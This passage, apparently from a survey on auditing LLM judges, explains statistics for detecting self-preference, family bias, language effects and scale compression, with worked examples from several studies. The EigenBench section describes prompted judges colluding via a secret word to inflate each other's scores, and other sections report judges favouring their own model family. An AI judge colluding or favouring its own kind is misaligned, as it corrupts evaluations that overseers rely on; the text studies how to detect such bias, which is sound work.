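An author whose answers have a quality of 8 gets a score of 6.5, a gap of −1.5. An author whose answers have a quality of 4 gets 4.5, a gap of +0.5. The permutation test would easily detect this two-point difference between the gaps, even though the judge can't be favouring either author, because the formula doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

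The table compares this judge with a partial one that has a slope of 1, takes 1.5 points from author P and gives author Q an extra 0.5:

| Author | Quality | Compressed judge | Partial judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 6 | 5.5 |
| P | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| P | 9 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Q | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5.5 |

Both judges give P an average of 6.5 and Q an average of 4.5. They differ only in how far apart they score answers by the same author. P's best answer is two points better than P's worst, and the compressed judge scores it one point higher while the partial judge scores it two points higher. The regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used to measure self-preference can detect this difference if it has a term for each author. For the compressed judge, the slope is 0.5 and the two author terms are equal. For the partial judge, the slope is 1 and the terms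 are two points apart. The audit needs both good and bad answers from each author, because no analysis could tell the two judges apart if all of P's answers had a quality of exactly 8 and all of Q's exactly 4.

The auditor can also compare the judge's scores for the two authors using only answers that people scored alike. If P and Q each wrote an answer that people scored 6, the compressed judge would give both a 5.5, while the partial judge would give P's a 4.5 and Q's a 6.5. This comparison works even if the relationship between the judge's scores and people's scores isn't a straight line.

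With either method, noisy human ratings tend to make strong authors look favoured, as they do in tests of self-preference. The Rasch model has no separate slope for each rater, so a rater that compresses the scale could appear biased about a group only because the comments about that group were more hateful on average.

### A difference that could be noise

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people worked with GPT or Claude models to produce images, job application messages and funny acronyms. GPT-5 then scored the results from 1 to 5. On the sample that people also rated, the averages were:

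| Work made with | GPT-5's average | Human average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.16 |

The sample was too small to settle whether GPT-5 favours GPT work, as the earlier sample-size calculation suggested. The paper reports a difference of 0.18 points between the gaps (p = 0.07). That implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.38, so the true difference could be zero or about twice the measured one.

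Compression probably doesn't explain the difference, because people gave the GPT work slightly higher scores, and a compressed scale would have made its gap smaller than Claude's. Even if the difference is real, it may not be family preference. GPT-5 was one of the three GPT models that people had worked with, so some of the extra credit could have gone to its own work.

The paper also warns that GPT-5's scores are more reliable for Claude work than for GPT work, since their correlation with the human scores was 0.48 for Claude work and 0.18 for GPT work. The reported p-values imply that each correlation is based on only 27 cases. With so few cases, a gap this large would arise by chance more than 20% of the time even if the judge were equally accurate for both families.

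### Family preference when no judge scores itself

Awuni and colleagues ran a much larger test of family preference in September 2026, with a panel of four model families in which no judge scored its own answers. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families to 194 prompts, in both orders, which makes 9,312 verdicts. A win counted as 1, and a tie or a verdict that changed with the order counted as a half. The table shows how much support each family's answers got from the judge of the same family and from the other three judges:

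| Family | Same-family judge | Other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.)

All four differences are statistically significant. Each row compares judges that assessed the same answers, but a same-family judge may still notice real strengths that the other judges miss. To check, two researchers compared 400 pairs without knowing which models wrote them, and agreed on 266. Adding their shared verdicts to the analysis barely changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382 on a log-odds scale. If the favoured answers had been better, the effect should have shrunk.

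The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The average effect was 6.7 points, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 across 72 versions of the analysis. Removing the Qwen judge reduced the average to 3.7.

Compression could also account for some of the effect. A judge that can't tell answers apart gives every family about 50%, which overrates a weak family. Gemma's judge reversed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs when the order changed, and the other judges gave Gemma's answers less than 50%, so part of Gemma's 8.4 points may come from poor judgment. A rough correction uses the share of pairs on which a judge kept its verdict as its slope. This lowers Gemma's figure to about 6 points and the average for all four families to 5.7, so most of the effect remains.

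Familiarity may explain more of the family effect. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a same-family answer as to a token of another family's answer. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't call familiarity the cause, because similar training could both make an answer more predictable to a judge and lead the judge to favor it. Settling the question would require changing how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

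Even so, the choice of judges can change the winner. When one judge on a panel came from the same family as one of the two authors, 18.5% of the winners differed from those picked by a panel with one judge from each family.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own developers. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) applied Awuni and colleagues' comparison to Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges and described the biases as rather small.

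*Feedback Forensics* (2025) tests for family bias in ratings of personality traits. It replaces a Gemini judge with a Claude judge and measures how the ratings of Gemini and Claude models change relative to those of GPT models, which belong to neither judge's family. Ratings changed significantly on 17 of 40 traits for the Gemini models and 13 for the Claude models, where chance would produce about two. The average changes were small: Gemini's ratings fell by 0.025 and Claude's rose by 0.016. The ratings measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, so these changes don't necessarily mean that a judge would score its own family's answers higher for quality.

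A harsh judge can hide favouritism, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) illustrates. Its two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, scored AI agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks:

| Measure | Judge | GPT agent | Claude agent | Gemini agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of description | GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
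| Quality of description | Gemini 3.1 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Task accuracy | GPT-5.4 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Task accuracy | Gemini 3.1 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

On description quality, the Gemini judge gave the GPT agent a higher score than the GPT judge did, but it was more lenient with all three agents. Taking the GPT agent's lead over the Gemini agent under the GPT judge and subtracting its lead under the Gemini judge removes that difference in leniency. The result is (0.48 − 0.60) − (0.58 − 0.67) = −0.03, so there is no sign of favouritism. The same calculation for task accuracy gives +0.11, made up of 0.06 from the GPT judge and 0.05 from the Gemini judge if both treated Claude fairly. The paper reports no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. That is true across the two measures, and both judges ranked the agents in the same order on task accuracy, but 0.11 is more than the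 GPT judge's gap between the Claude and Gemini agents.

### Showing the judge who wrote what

In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write 420 questions, answer all of them and score each other's answers from 1 to 10. The models scored the answers once with the names of the answering models visible and once without. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others'.

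In a third round, the judges saw no names, but the answers always appeared in the same order. The author whose answer came first scored 0.39 points higher than when the order was random. Without shuffling the answers, researchers could mistake this effect of position for favouritism.

The judges also differed in harshness, but correcting for this hardly changed the ranking. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.993, and no model moved by more than one place. This is expected when every judge scores nearly every author, because a harsh judge then lowers every average except its own, which excludes the scores it gave itself. With 12 models, a judge one point harsher than the rest would gain an advantage of 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09.

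A ranking that stays the same after this correction may still be unfair, because subtracting the same amount from all of a judge's scores doesn't remove favouritism towards one author. Margalit and colleagues' test with and without names is better evidence, though it can only detect bias that depends on the names.

### The same content in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether language affects a judge's scores. It used a set of questions and answers in English and 22 other languages, translated by professionals. The content was the same in every language, so a fair judge should have given it the same score.

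Four prompted judges scored the answers from 1 to 5, and their average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Zhou and colleagues also tested four reward models, which are trained to score answers. The reward models' scores tended to be higher for languages with less text on the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between score and the amount of text. Two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with ranges of 0.63 and 1.28 points on safety questions.

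The usual check on a multilingual judge doesn't detect whether it scores one language higher than another. It measures how often the judge scores the better of two answers higher, and both answers are in the same language, so any bonus for that language cancels out. One reward model, Skywork-LLaMA-8B, picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues set a single pass mark for all languages, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. For a question asking why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse answer, which accepted the premise, failed in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian translation with +3.57.

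The judges might be more lenient in some languages, or they might just be worse at telling good answers from bad. *MM-Eval* (2024) found the second pattern. In languages with less training data, judges gave poor answers higher scores and good answers lower ones. An invented example shows how either pattern can produce the same average:

| | English | Lenient language | Compressed language |
|---|---|---|---|
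| Good answer | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.0 |
| Bad answer | 2.0 | 2.25 | 3.0 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

An auditor can distinguish the two patterns by calculating the change separately for good and bad answers. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that both occur. When they subtracted each language's average bonus, the differences in pass rates shrank by 60.9% on average. Some of the remaining difference arose because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others, which subtracting a constant can't fix.

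The correction also relies on identifying the language correctly. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a standard language detector labelled 44% of the texts as English. English answers usually scored lower, so the pass mark for English was lower, and 75% of the mixed texts passed it instead of the intended 50%.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured uncertainty by how low a probability a model assigned to the whole answer, and languages with higher uncertainty got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.81. But the average uncertainty per token hardly differed between languages, so the total mostly reflects how many tokens are used to write the answer in each language. Within a single language, the less predictable chat answers usually got lower scores. A different measure, how much a judge's verdicts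 varied when repeated, gave correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 for two prompted judges. Uncertainty may therefore explain part of the difference in scores between languages, but language still predicted the score after they controlled for the first measure.

### EigenBench's table of trust

When judges score values such as kindness, there may be no agreed human reference. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, rank models on such values using only the models' judgments of each other. Each judge reads a list of criteria and compares pairs of answers in both orders, without knowing who wrote them. If the judge picks a different winner after the swap, the pair counts as a tie. From these verdicts, a statistical model estimates how likely each judge would be to choose each author's answer as the best of all. The results form a table in which every row adds up to 1, as in this invented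 example:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Judge B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Judge C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Judge B's even row means it doesn't favor any author. It may be unable to tell their answers apart, or it may choose by position, which would also produce an even row because verdicts that reverse when the answers are swapped count as ties. Judge A's 0.60 for itself suggests self-preference, because the other two judges give A only 0.33 and 0.30.

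EigenBench doesn't simply average the columns. It gives more weight to judges that score well themselves, on the assumption that a kind model, for example, is better at recognising kindness:

score of j = Σ (score of judge i × trust of i in j)

In the example, the column averages are 0.41 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.21 for C, while the weighted scores are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Judge A's trust in itself raises its score directly and also indirectly, because a higher score gives its judgments more weight.

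Colluding judges could exploit this weighting. Suppose a panel has three honest judges that trust all five models equally, and two colluders that place 90% of their trust in themselves and each other. A plain average would give the colluders 60% of the total score, but the weighted average would give them 80%.

Chang and colleagues tested a simple form of collusion. They started with three versions of GPT-4.1 Mini, each with a different personality, and added up to five copies with instructions to use the secret word "plebeian" and to prefer any answer containing it. The colluders' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The three original versions kept similar scores even when outnumbered, but Chang and colleagues had rescaled those scores to keep their average fixed. The scores therefore show how the three compared with each other, not whether they lost ground to the colluders. The colluders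 didn't always follow their instructions, and Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful prompt would let a colluding majority dominate the ranking.

The table could help expose such a group, because its members would trust each other much more than outsiders trust them. Family preference produces the same pattern, so the table alone can't show whether the cause is a secret word, shared training or a shared opinion about what kindness means.

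Chang and colleagues also compared the models with seven people, who judged answers from eight models for kindness. They calculated a row of trust for each person, like the ones in the table, and measured its distance from other rows as the sum of the absolute differences. A distance of 0 means two judges spread their trust identically, and 2 is the maximum. The mean distance was 0.3133 between people and 0.3130 between people and models. They concluded that models approximate human judgments about as closely as people approximate each other.

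The near-perfect match is partly due to an averaging error. The average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Leaving out those seven zeros raises the average from 0.3133 to 0.366 (0.3133 × 49/42), so on this measure the models were closer to people than people were to each other.

That doesn't make the models better judges of kindness than people. Each person judged only about 50 scenarios, so their rows contain a lot of random error, and comparing two people counts that error twice. The models' rows were based on many more verdicts. A judge that trusted all eight models equally might also be fairly close to everyone, so the distance between people and such an even row would be a useful baseline. The seven people included some of the researchers, and with so few raters, one person with unusual views could change the average considerably.

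## Comparing the judge with human ratings

When people have rated the same answers, an auditor can compare the judge's scores directly with theirs. Studies often summarize this comparison with a single number, usually a correlation, but a judge's scores can correlate perfectly with the human ratings and still differ from every one of them.

### What each statistic measures

Suppose people score four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8, and three judges score the same answers:

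| | Judge L | Judge C | Judge N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4, 2, 8, 6 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Mean gap | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Root-mean-square error | 2.00 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.14 | −0.33 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Correlation measures how closely the pairs of human and judge scores follow a rising straight line. Judge L scores every answer 2 points higher than people do, but its correlation with their scores is 1 because adding the same amount to every score leaves the line straight. Rank correlation is also 1 because it uses only the order of the answers, which doesn't change. But with a pass mark of 7, people would pass one answer and judge L would pass two.

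The mean gap is the judge's average score minus the human average. It exposes judge L immediately, but it is zero for judge N, whose errors cancel out. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) doesn't let errors cancel, because it squares each gap before averaging and then takes the square root. Judges L and N both have an RMSE of 2, for different reasons:

RMSE² = mean gap² + variance of the gaps

For judge L this is 4 + 0, and for judge N it is 0 + 4. Subtracting 2 from all of L's scores would make them match the human ratings exactly, but adding or subtracting a constant would not help N.

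*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the size of a judge's errors from its overall bias, for five judges that graded answers about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and dialect. GPT-5.4's grades differed from the human grades by 10.2 percentage points on average, but were only 1.1 points too low overall because most of its errors cancelled out. The other four judges were too lenient overall, by 2.0 to 6.6 points. Only one native speaker graded each answer, so these gaps include an unknown amount of human error.

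The slope from the score model, measured here against the human scores, depends on both the correlation and the spread of the scores:

slope = correlation × (judge's standard deviation / people's standard deviation)

Judge C has a slope of 0.5 because its scores are half as spread out as people's. Judge N uses the same four scores as people but has a slope of 0.6 because it puts them in the wrong order. So a low slope indicates scale compression only if poor ranking doesn't explain it.

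Cohen's kappa counts exact matches and allows for those that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed matches − chance matches) / (1 − chance matches)

Judge L never matches the human score. Pairing its scores with the human scores at random would produce matches 3 times in 16, so its kappa is (0 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = −0.23. Kappa treats a score that is one point off as no better than one that is six points off. Weighted kappa penalises larger gaps more, usually by squaring them:

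weighted kappa = 1 − average squared gap / average squared gap under random pairing

For judge L this is 1 − 4/14 = 0.71, which is fairly high even though the judge gave every answer the wrong score. Reporting the mean gap and the slope along with the correlation would be enough to distinguish the three judges.

Correlation also depends on which answers the auditor picks. If a judge's only fault is random error with a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with the deserved scores is 0.89 when those scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 0.45 when they have a standard deviation of 0.5. Its RMSE is 1 in both cases. An auditor therefore can't tell which of two judges is better by comparing correlations measured on different sets of answers.

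### Twelve judges mark the same essays

Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of essay judges shows how much a correlation can leave out. It covered 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays from four sets in a public collection. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored every Portuguese essay three times on the exam's five criteria, each worth up to 200 points. Eleven of them also scored the English essays. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and tests before collecting any scores, and the model calls cost about $460 in total.

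Two trained raters had independently scored each English essay. Each Portuguese essay had one human score, from a website that marks practice essays, with no record of who gave it.

These are the Portuguese results for six of the twelve judges:

| Judge | Mean gap, in points | Correlation | Weighted kappa | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 |
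| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 |

The table includes the most and least severe judges, which are 219 points apart, and the lowest and highest of the twelve correlations. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same correlation with human ratings, but Sonnet scored the essays 149 points lower on average.

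Removing the mean gap from the RMSE reverses the order of some judges. Sonnet 4.6 would then have the smallest error of the twelve, √(243² − 189²) = 153 points, and Llama 3.3, the only lenient judge, would have the largest, about 180. Most of the difference in RMSE between the judges therefore came from severity, which an auditor can correct. The remaining error of roughly 150 points is harder to remove, and some of it must come from errors in the human scores.

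Trained human raters differ much less in severity than LLM judges do. On each English set, the two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the 11 judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will usually span a wider range than two raters because there are more of them, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much. However, trained raters have usually practised with the same rubric, while the judges had only a written guide.

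The judges ranked the English essays almost as well as people did. The best judge's correlation with one trained rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 across the four sets, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other rater. The best judge had a lower RMSE than the other rater on only one set (2.63 points against 2.74). On another, its RMSE was almost twice the other rater's (3.54 against 1.88).

A judge's severity on one task was a poor guide to its severity on another. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient in Portuguese but scored the English essays too low by 19% of the score range. Even on the same Portuguese essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some judges much harsher and others more lenient. An auditor therefore needs to measure a judge's severity with the rubric it will use and the kind of answers it will score.

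### Severity and the choice of judge

Severity lowers weighted kappa, so correcting for it might change which judge looks best. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's mean gap on half the Portuguese essays and subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half. He then compared the judges' rankings by weighted kappa before and after this correction. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029. Random corrections can produce reversals of up to 0.107, so there was no evidence that severity had distorted the ranking.

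This null result is weak evidence because the weighted kappas of all twelve judges spanned only 0.20, and the test could detect only reversals of more than half that size.

### Compression created by sorting

At first, the Portuguese scores seemed severely compressed. When Sunkavalli sorted the essays into fifths by human score, the judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 points below them for the strongest.

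Sorting essays by a noisy score creates this pattern even if the judge is perfect. If every essay deserves a 6, a perfect judge gives every essay a 6. If a human rater gives those same essays a 4, a 6 or an 8 at random, the judge looks 2 points too generous on the essays the rater scored 4, and 2 points too harsh on those the rater scored 8. The rater's errors determine which essays look weak or strong, and the judge doesn't repeat those errors. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

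A second rater solves the problem. The auditor sorts the essays by the first rater's scores and measures the judge's gap from the second rater, whose errors are unrelated to the sorting. In the example, the second rater's scores average 6 in every group, so the judge's average gap is zero in each. If the judge really compressed its scores, the gap would still fall from the weak essays to the strong ones.

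Sunkavalli ran this check on the English essays. All 11 judges showed compression on sets 1 and 7. The median fall was 0.72 points on set 1, where the scale has a range of 5, and 3.28 points on set 7, where the range is 12. Set 2 showed no compression, and on set 8, which contains long narratives, the judges spread the essays out more than people did. The Portuguese essays have no second rater, so Sunkavalli treats their figures as upper limits.

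The lower end of the scale may explain some of these differences. A harsh judge can't take many points off an essay that already deserves nearly the lowest score, so its gap will be smaller on weak essays. The judges were harshest on the two sets that showed compression, where their scores averaged 24% and 31% of the range too low, compared with 14% on set 2 and 8% on set 8. Four sets are too few to confirm this explanation, but an auditor could test it by leaving out essays near the bottom of the scale.

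### A halo result that reversed

To measure halo, Sunkavalli fitted a Rasch model and calculated the residual of each score after accounting for the essay, the judge and the criterion. Halo makes these residuals high or low together, so the measure is their average correlation across criteria.

In the comparison planned in advance, halo averaged 0.26 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for the trained raters on English sets 7 and 8. The difference narrowly exceeded the threshold of 0.10, which suggested that judges showed more halo than people. But the two groups scored different essays on different criteria, and the human average combined values near zero on set 7 with 0.26 on set 8.

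Sunkavalli then had the judges score sets 7 and 8 on the same traits as the raters and fitted one model to everyone's scores:

| Set | Median halo of judges | Range across judges | Halo of the two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the second comparison, the human raters seemed to show more halo than most of the judges. The raters' scores had not changed, but their estimated halo on set 7 had risen from almost nothing to about 0.4. One likely reason is that the statistical model included 11 judges and only two raters, so the judges largely determined its estimate of each essay's quality. If a rater liked an essay more than the judges did, the rater's scores would be above that estimate on every trait, and the model would count the difference as halo. The second comparison may therefore be biased against the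 raters. Sunkavalli considers the question open and acknowledges that the check might never have happened if the first test had found no excess halo.

### Comparing estimates of quality

A score depends on the quality of the answer and on how good an answer must be to earn that score. Item response theory, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates these separately. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, from February 2026, applies one such method, the graded response model, to seven judges:

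P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (quality − threshold k)))

As in the Rasch model, each score has its own threshold. When α is high, the judge almost always gives at least a 4 to answers just above the threshold for a 4 and almost never to those just below it. With a low α, the probability of getting at least a 4 rises gradually around that threshold.

The procedure has two stages. Each judge first scores the answers with the original prompt and with three slightly altered versions, which contain typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. If the results are stable, the researchers compare the quality estimates from the judge's scores with those from human scores. They start with how far apart the ends of the scale are:

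breadth = median quality of answers with the top score − median quality of answers with the bottom score

breadth ratio = judge's breadth / people's breadth

A judge that gives the top and bottom scores only to extreme answers will have a ratio above 1. Almost every combination of judge and criterion had a ratio above 1. Most ratios for text were between 1 and 2.5, and those for the visual quality of images edited according to written instructions were between 3.5 and 4.4.

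The study also measures the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of quality estimates, and suggests that a breadth ratio near 1 with a large distance means the judge is too lenient or too strict. This test doesn't seem to detect a constant offset between the judge's scores and the human scores. The model's starting assumption is that quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whoever gave the scores. Judge L's scores of 4, 6, 8 and 10 would therefore produce the same quality estimates as the human scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, with the thresholds attached to higher numbers. The distance would be zero, so an auditor using this method still needs to check the mean gap.

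The method is more useful for distinguishing two kinds of disagreement between judges and people. When judges rated the coherence of news summaries, their estimates rose steadily with the human score. They seemed to be measuring the same thing as people but on a different scale, so rescaling could partly fix the disagreement. When judges rated the visual quality of edited images, some judges' estimates levelled off or fell as the human score rose. Rescaling can't fix that, because those judges may have been responding to something other than what people meant by quality.

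The image judges also show that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Their reliability (the share of variance in the quality estimates that isn't due to uncertainty) was 0.80 to 0.96, well above the study's minimum of 0.7, but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings.

A reliability below 0.7 doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is bad either. The study treats it as a sign that a model may be fundamentally incapable of judging, but Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argues that reliability also depends on how much the answers differ. Zhu illustrates this with KR-20, an older measure of whether the items in a test or checklist agree with each other. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists, and Zhu had constructed the answers so that the correct verdicts were known.

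KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations that kept Haiku's error rate at 4.7%, changing only the answers being judged moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Haiku's errors were much more informative because they clearly showed that it was lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

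### Could the judge replace a human rater?

None of these statistics has an obvious pass mark, since even good human raters disagree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore ask whether the judge agrees with a group of raters at least as well as one of its own members does. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 answers. The test works as follows:

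1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each answer, check whether the judge or the missing rater is closer to the remaining raters' scores. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Test whether the judge's win rate is higher than the rater's win rate minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

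For example, suppose three raters score an answer 6, 7 and 8, and the judge scores it 7. When the rater who gave an 8 is left out, the judge's score is closer than that rater's to the remaining scores of 6 and 7. When the rater who gave a 7 is left out, the judge ties with that rater because both gave the same score.

The allowance makes a big difference. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With an allowance of 0.2 and no ties, a judge that wins only 45% of the time can still count as beating an expert if there are enough answers, because 0.45 is more than 0.55 − 0.2.

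Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On SummEval, the set of news summaries, closeness and correlation ranked two of the models differently. Mistral 7B had a correlation of 0.12 with people but was at least as close as the missing rater 62% of the time. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but was at least as close only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven distribution of human scores. When most summaries get the same score, a judge that sticks to that score will often be close without telling good summaries from bad.

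Adding four scored examples to the prompt raised the share of raters that GPT-4o mini beat on SummEval from 0% to an average of 77%. Its correlation with human ratings rose from 0.49 to 0.60. Calderon and colleagues think the examples brought the models' score distributions closer to people's.

A judge can pass this test and still have a systematic bias. For example, a judge might score every answer exactly 1 point too high, while a rater makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the other raters' average is correct, the judge will be closer to it than the rater whenever the rater is off by more than 1 point, which happens 62% of the time. With 100 answers, that is enough for the judge to beat the rater without being given any allowance.

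### Law exams and a newer version of the test

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni et al., 2025) used the test to validate the judge for a benchmark built from 340 Swiss law exams. The judge is a panel of GPT-4o, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek-V3, and each answer gets the lowest of the three scores. Three legal experts independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 and a weighted kappa of 0.49, and two experts' scores for the same answer differed by 1.95 points on average.

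The panel beat all three experts without any allowance, winning 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 comparisons. This is strong evidence that its scores were closer to the experts' consensus than a single expert's were. The margins may be somewhat inflated, because Fan and colleagues tried several judges and combinations, apparently on the same 50 answers.

Taking the lowest score counteracts leniency and stops a judge from raising its own answers' scores on its own. It doesn't remove self-preference completely, because all three judges also took the exams. If GPT-4o always scored its own answers generously, their lowest score would come from the other two judges. Other models' answers would get the lowest of three scores, which tends to be lower than the lowest of two.

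The test works best when the same people rate every answer, which rarely happens when crowdworkers each rate only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) is a version that avoids this problem. It draws three human ratings for each answer, replaces one with the judge's score, and checks how much agreement among the three changes. It repeats this with many random samples of answers and ratings.

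By default, the judge is allowed to increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human ratings have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, disagreement is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 and the allowance is 0.04. The alpha for the mixed trios must then exceed 0.56 by a margin that accounts for sampling error.

In simulations with 100 answers, judges that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 88% of the time, and less accurate judges passed under 5% of the time. On photographs with known labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

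When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 18 models tested across 20 datasets passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). Counting each model's best result from up to five kinds of prompt raised this to 47%, but trying several prompts also gives a weak judge more chances to pass by luck. Results varied widely by dataset, from every judge passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews to none passing on a dataset about loneliness, where human agreement was 0.90.

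Passing the test means little when the human raters barely agree with each other. A simulated judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. No test that compares a judge with human raters can detect a bias they share.

### What a correlation of 0.86 leaves unknown

Bloom, a tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as sabotage or encouraging a user's delusions. It generates scenarios that might trigger the behaviour, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. Transcripts that score 7 or more count as showing the behaviour.

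Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with scores from 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. They finalised the judge's instructions before labelling the transcripts, so the instructions were not tuned to these labels. But they had refined the instructions by studying mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and the other models might have done better with instructions tuned to them.

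With 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. These transcripts covered the full range of scores. In ordinary use, most transcripts might show little sign of the behaviour, so the correlation would probably be lower. Gupta and colleagues don't report how well two people would agree on the same transcripts, so it's hard to say how close 0.86 is to the best possible result. There were only about three transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours, so the judge could score one behaviour poorly without much effect on the overall correlation.

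A rank correlation also can't show whether the judge finds the behaviour in the right number of transcripts. Suppose people score ten transcripts 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and a judge scores each of them one point lower. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but if a score of 7 or more means the behaviour is present, people find it in five transcripts and the judge finds it in three.

Gupta and colleagues partly address this by grouping the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus agreed with people most often in the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic error. A small offset would matter most for transcripts near 7, the lowest score that counts as a case.

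Opus 4.1 then scored 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic. If it scored Claude models one point more leniently than the others, their rates of misbehaviour would look too low, but its correlation with human ratings across all 40 transcripts might hardly change. Comparing the average gap between judge and human scores on Claude transcripts with the average gap on the others would test for this leniency, but detecting a half-point difference would take far more than 40 human labels.

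## Correcting the scores and watching for change

An auditor who finds a fault in a judge can often correct its scores without changing the judge itself. This takes an anchor set, a fixed set of answers that people have rated and the judge has also scored. The right correction depends on the fault:

| Fault | What it looks like on the anchors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
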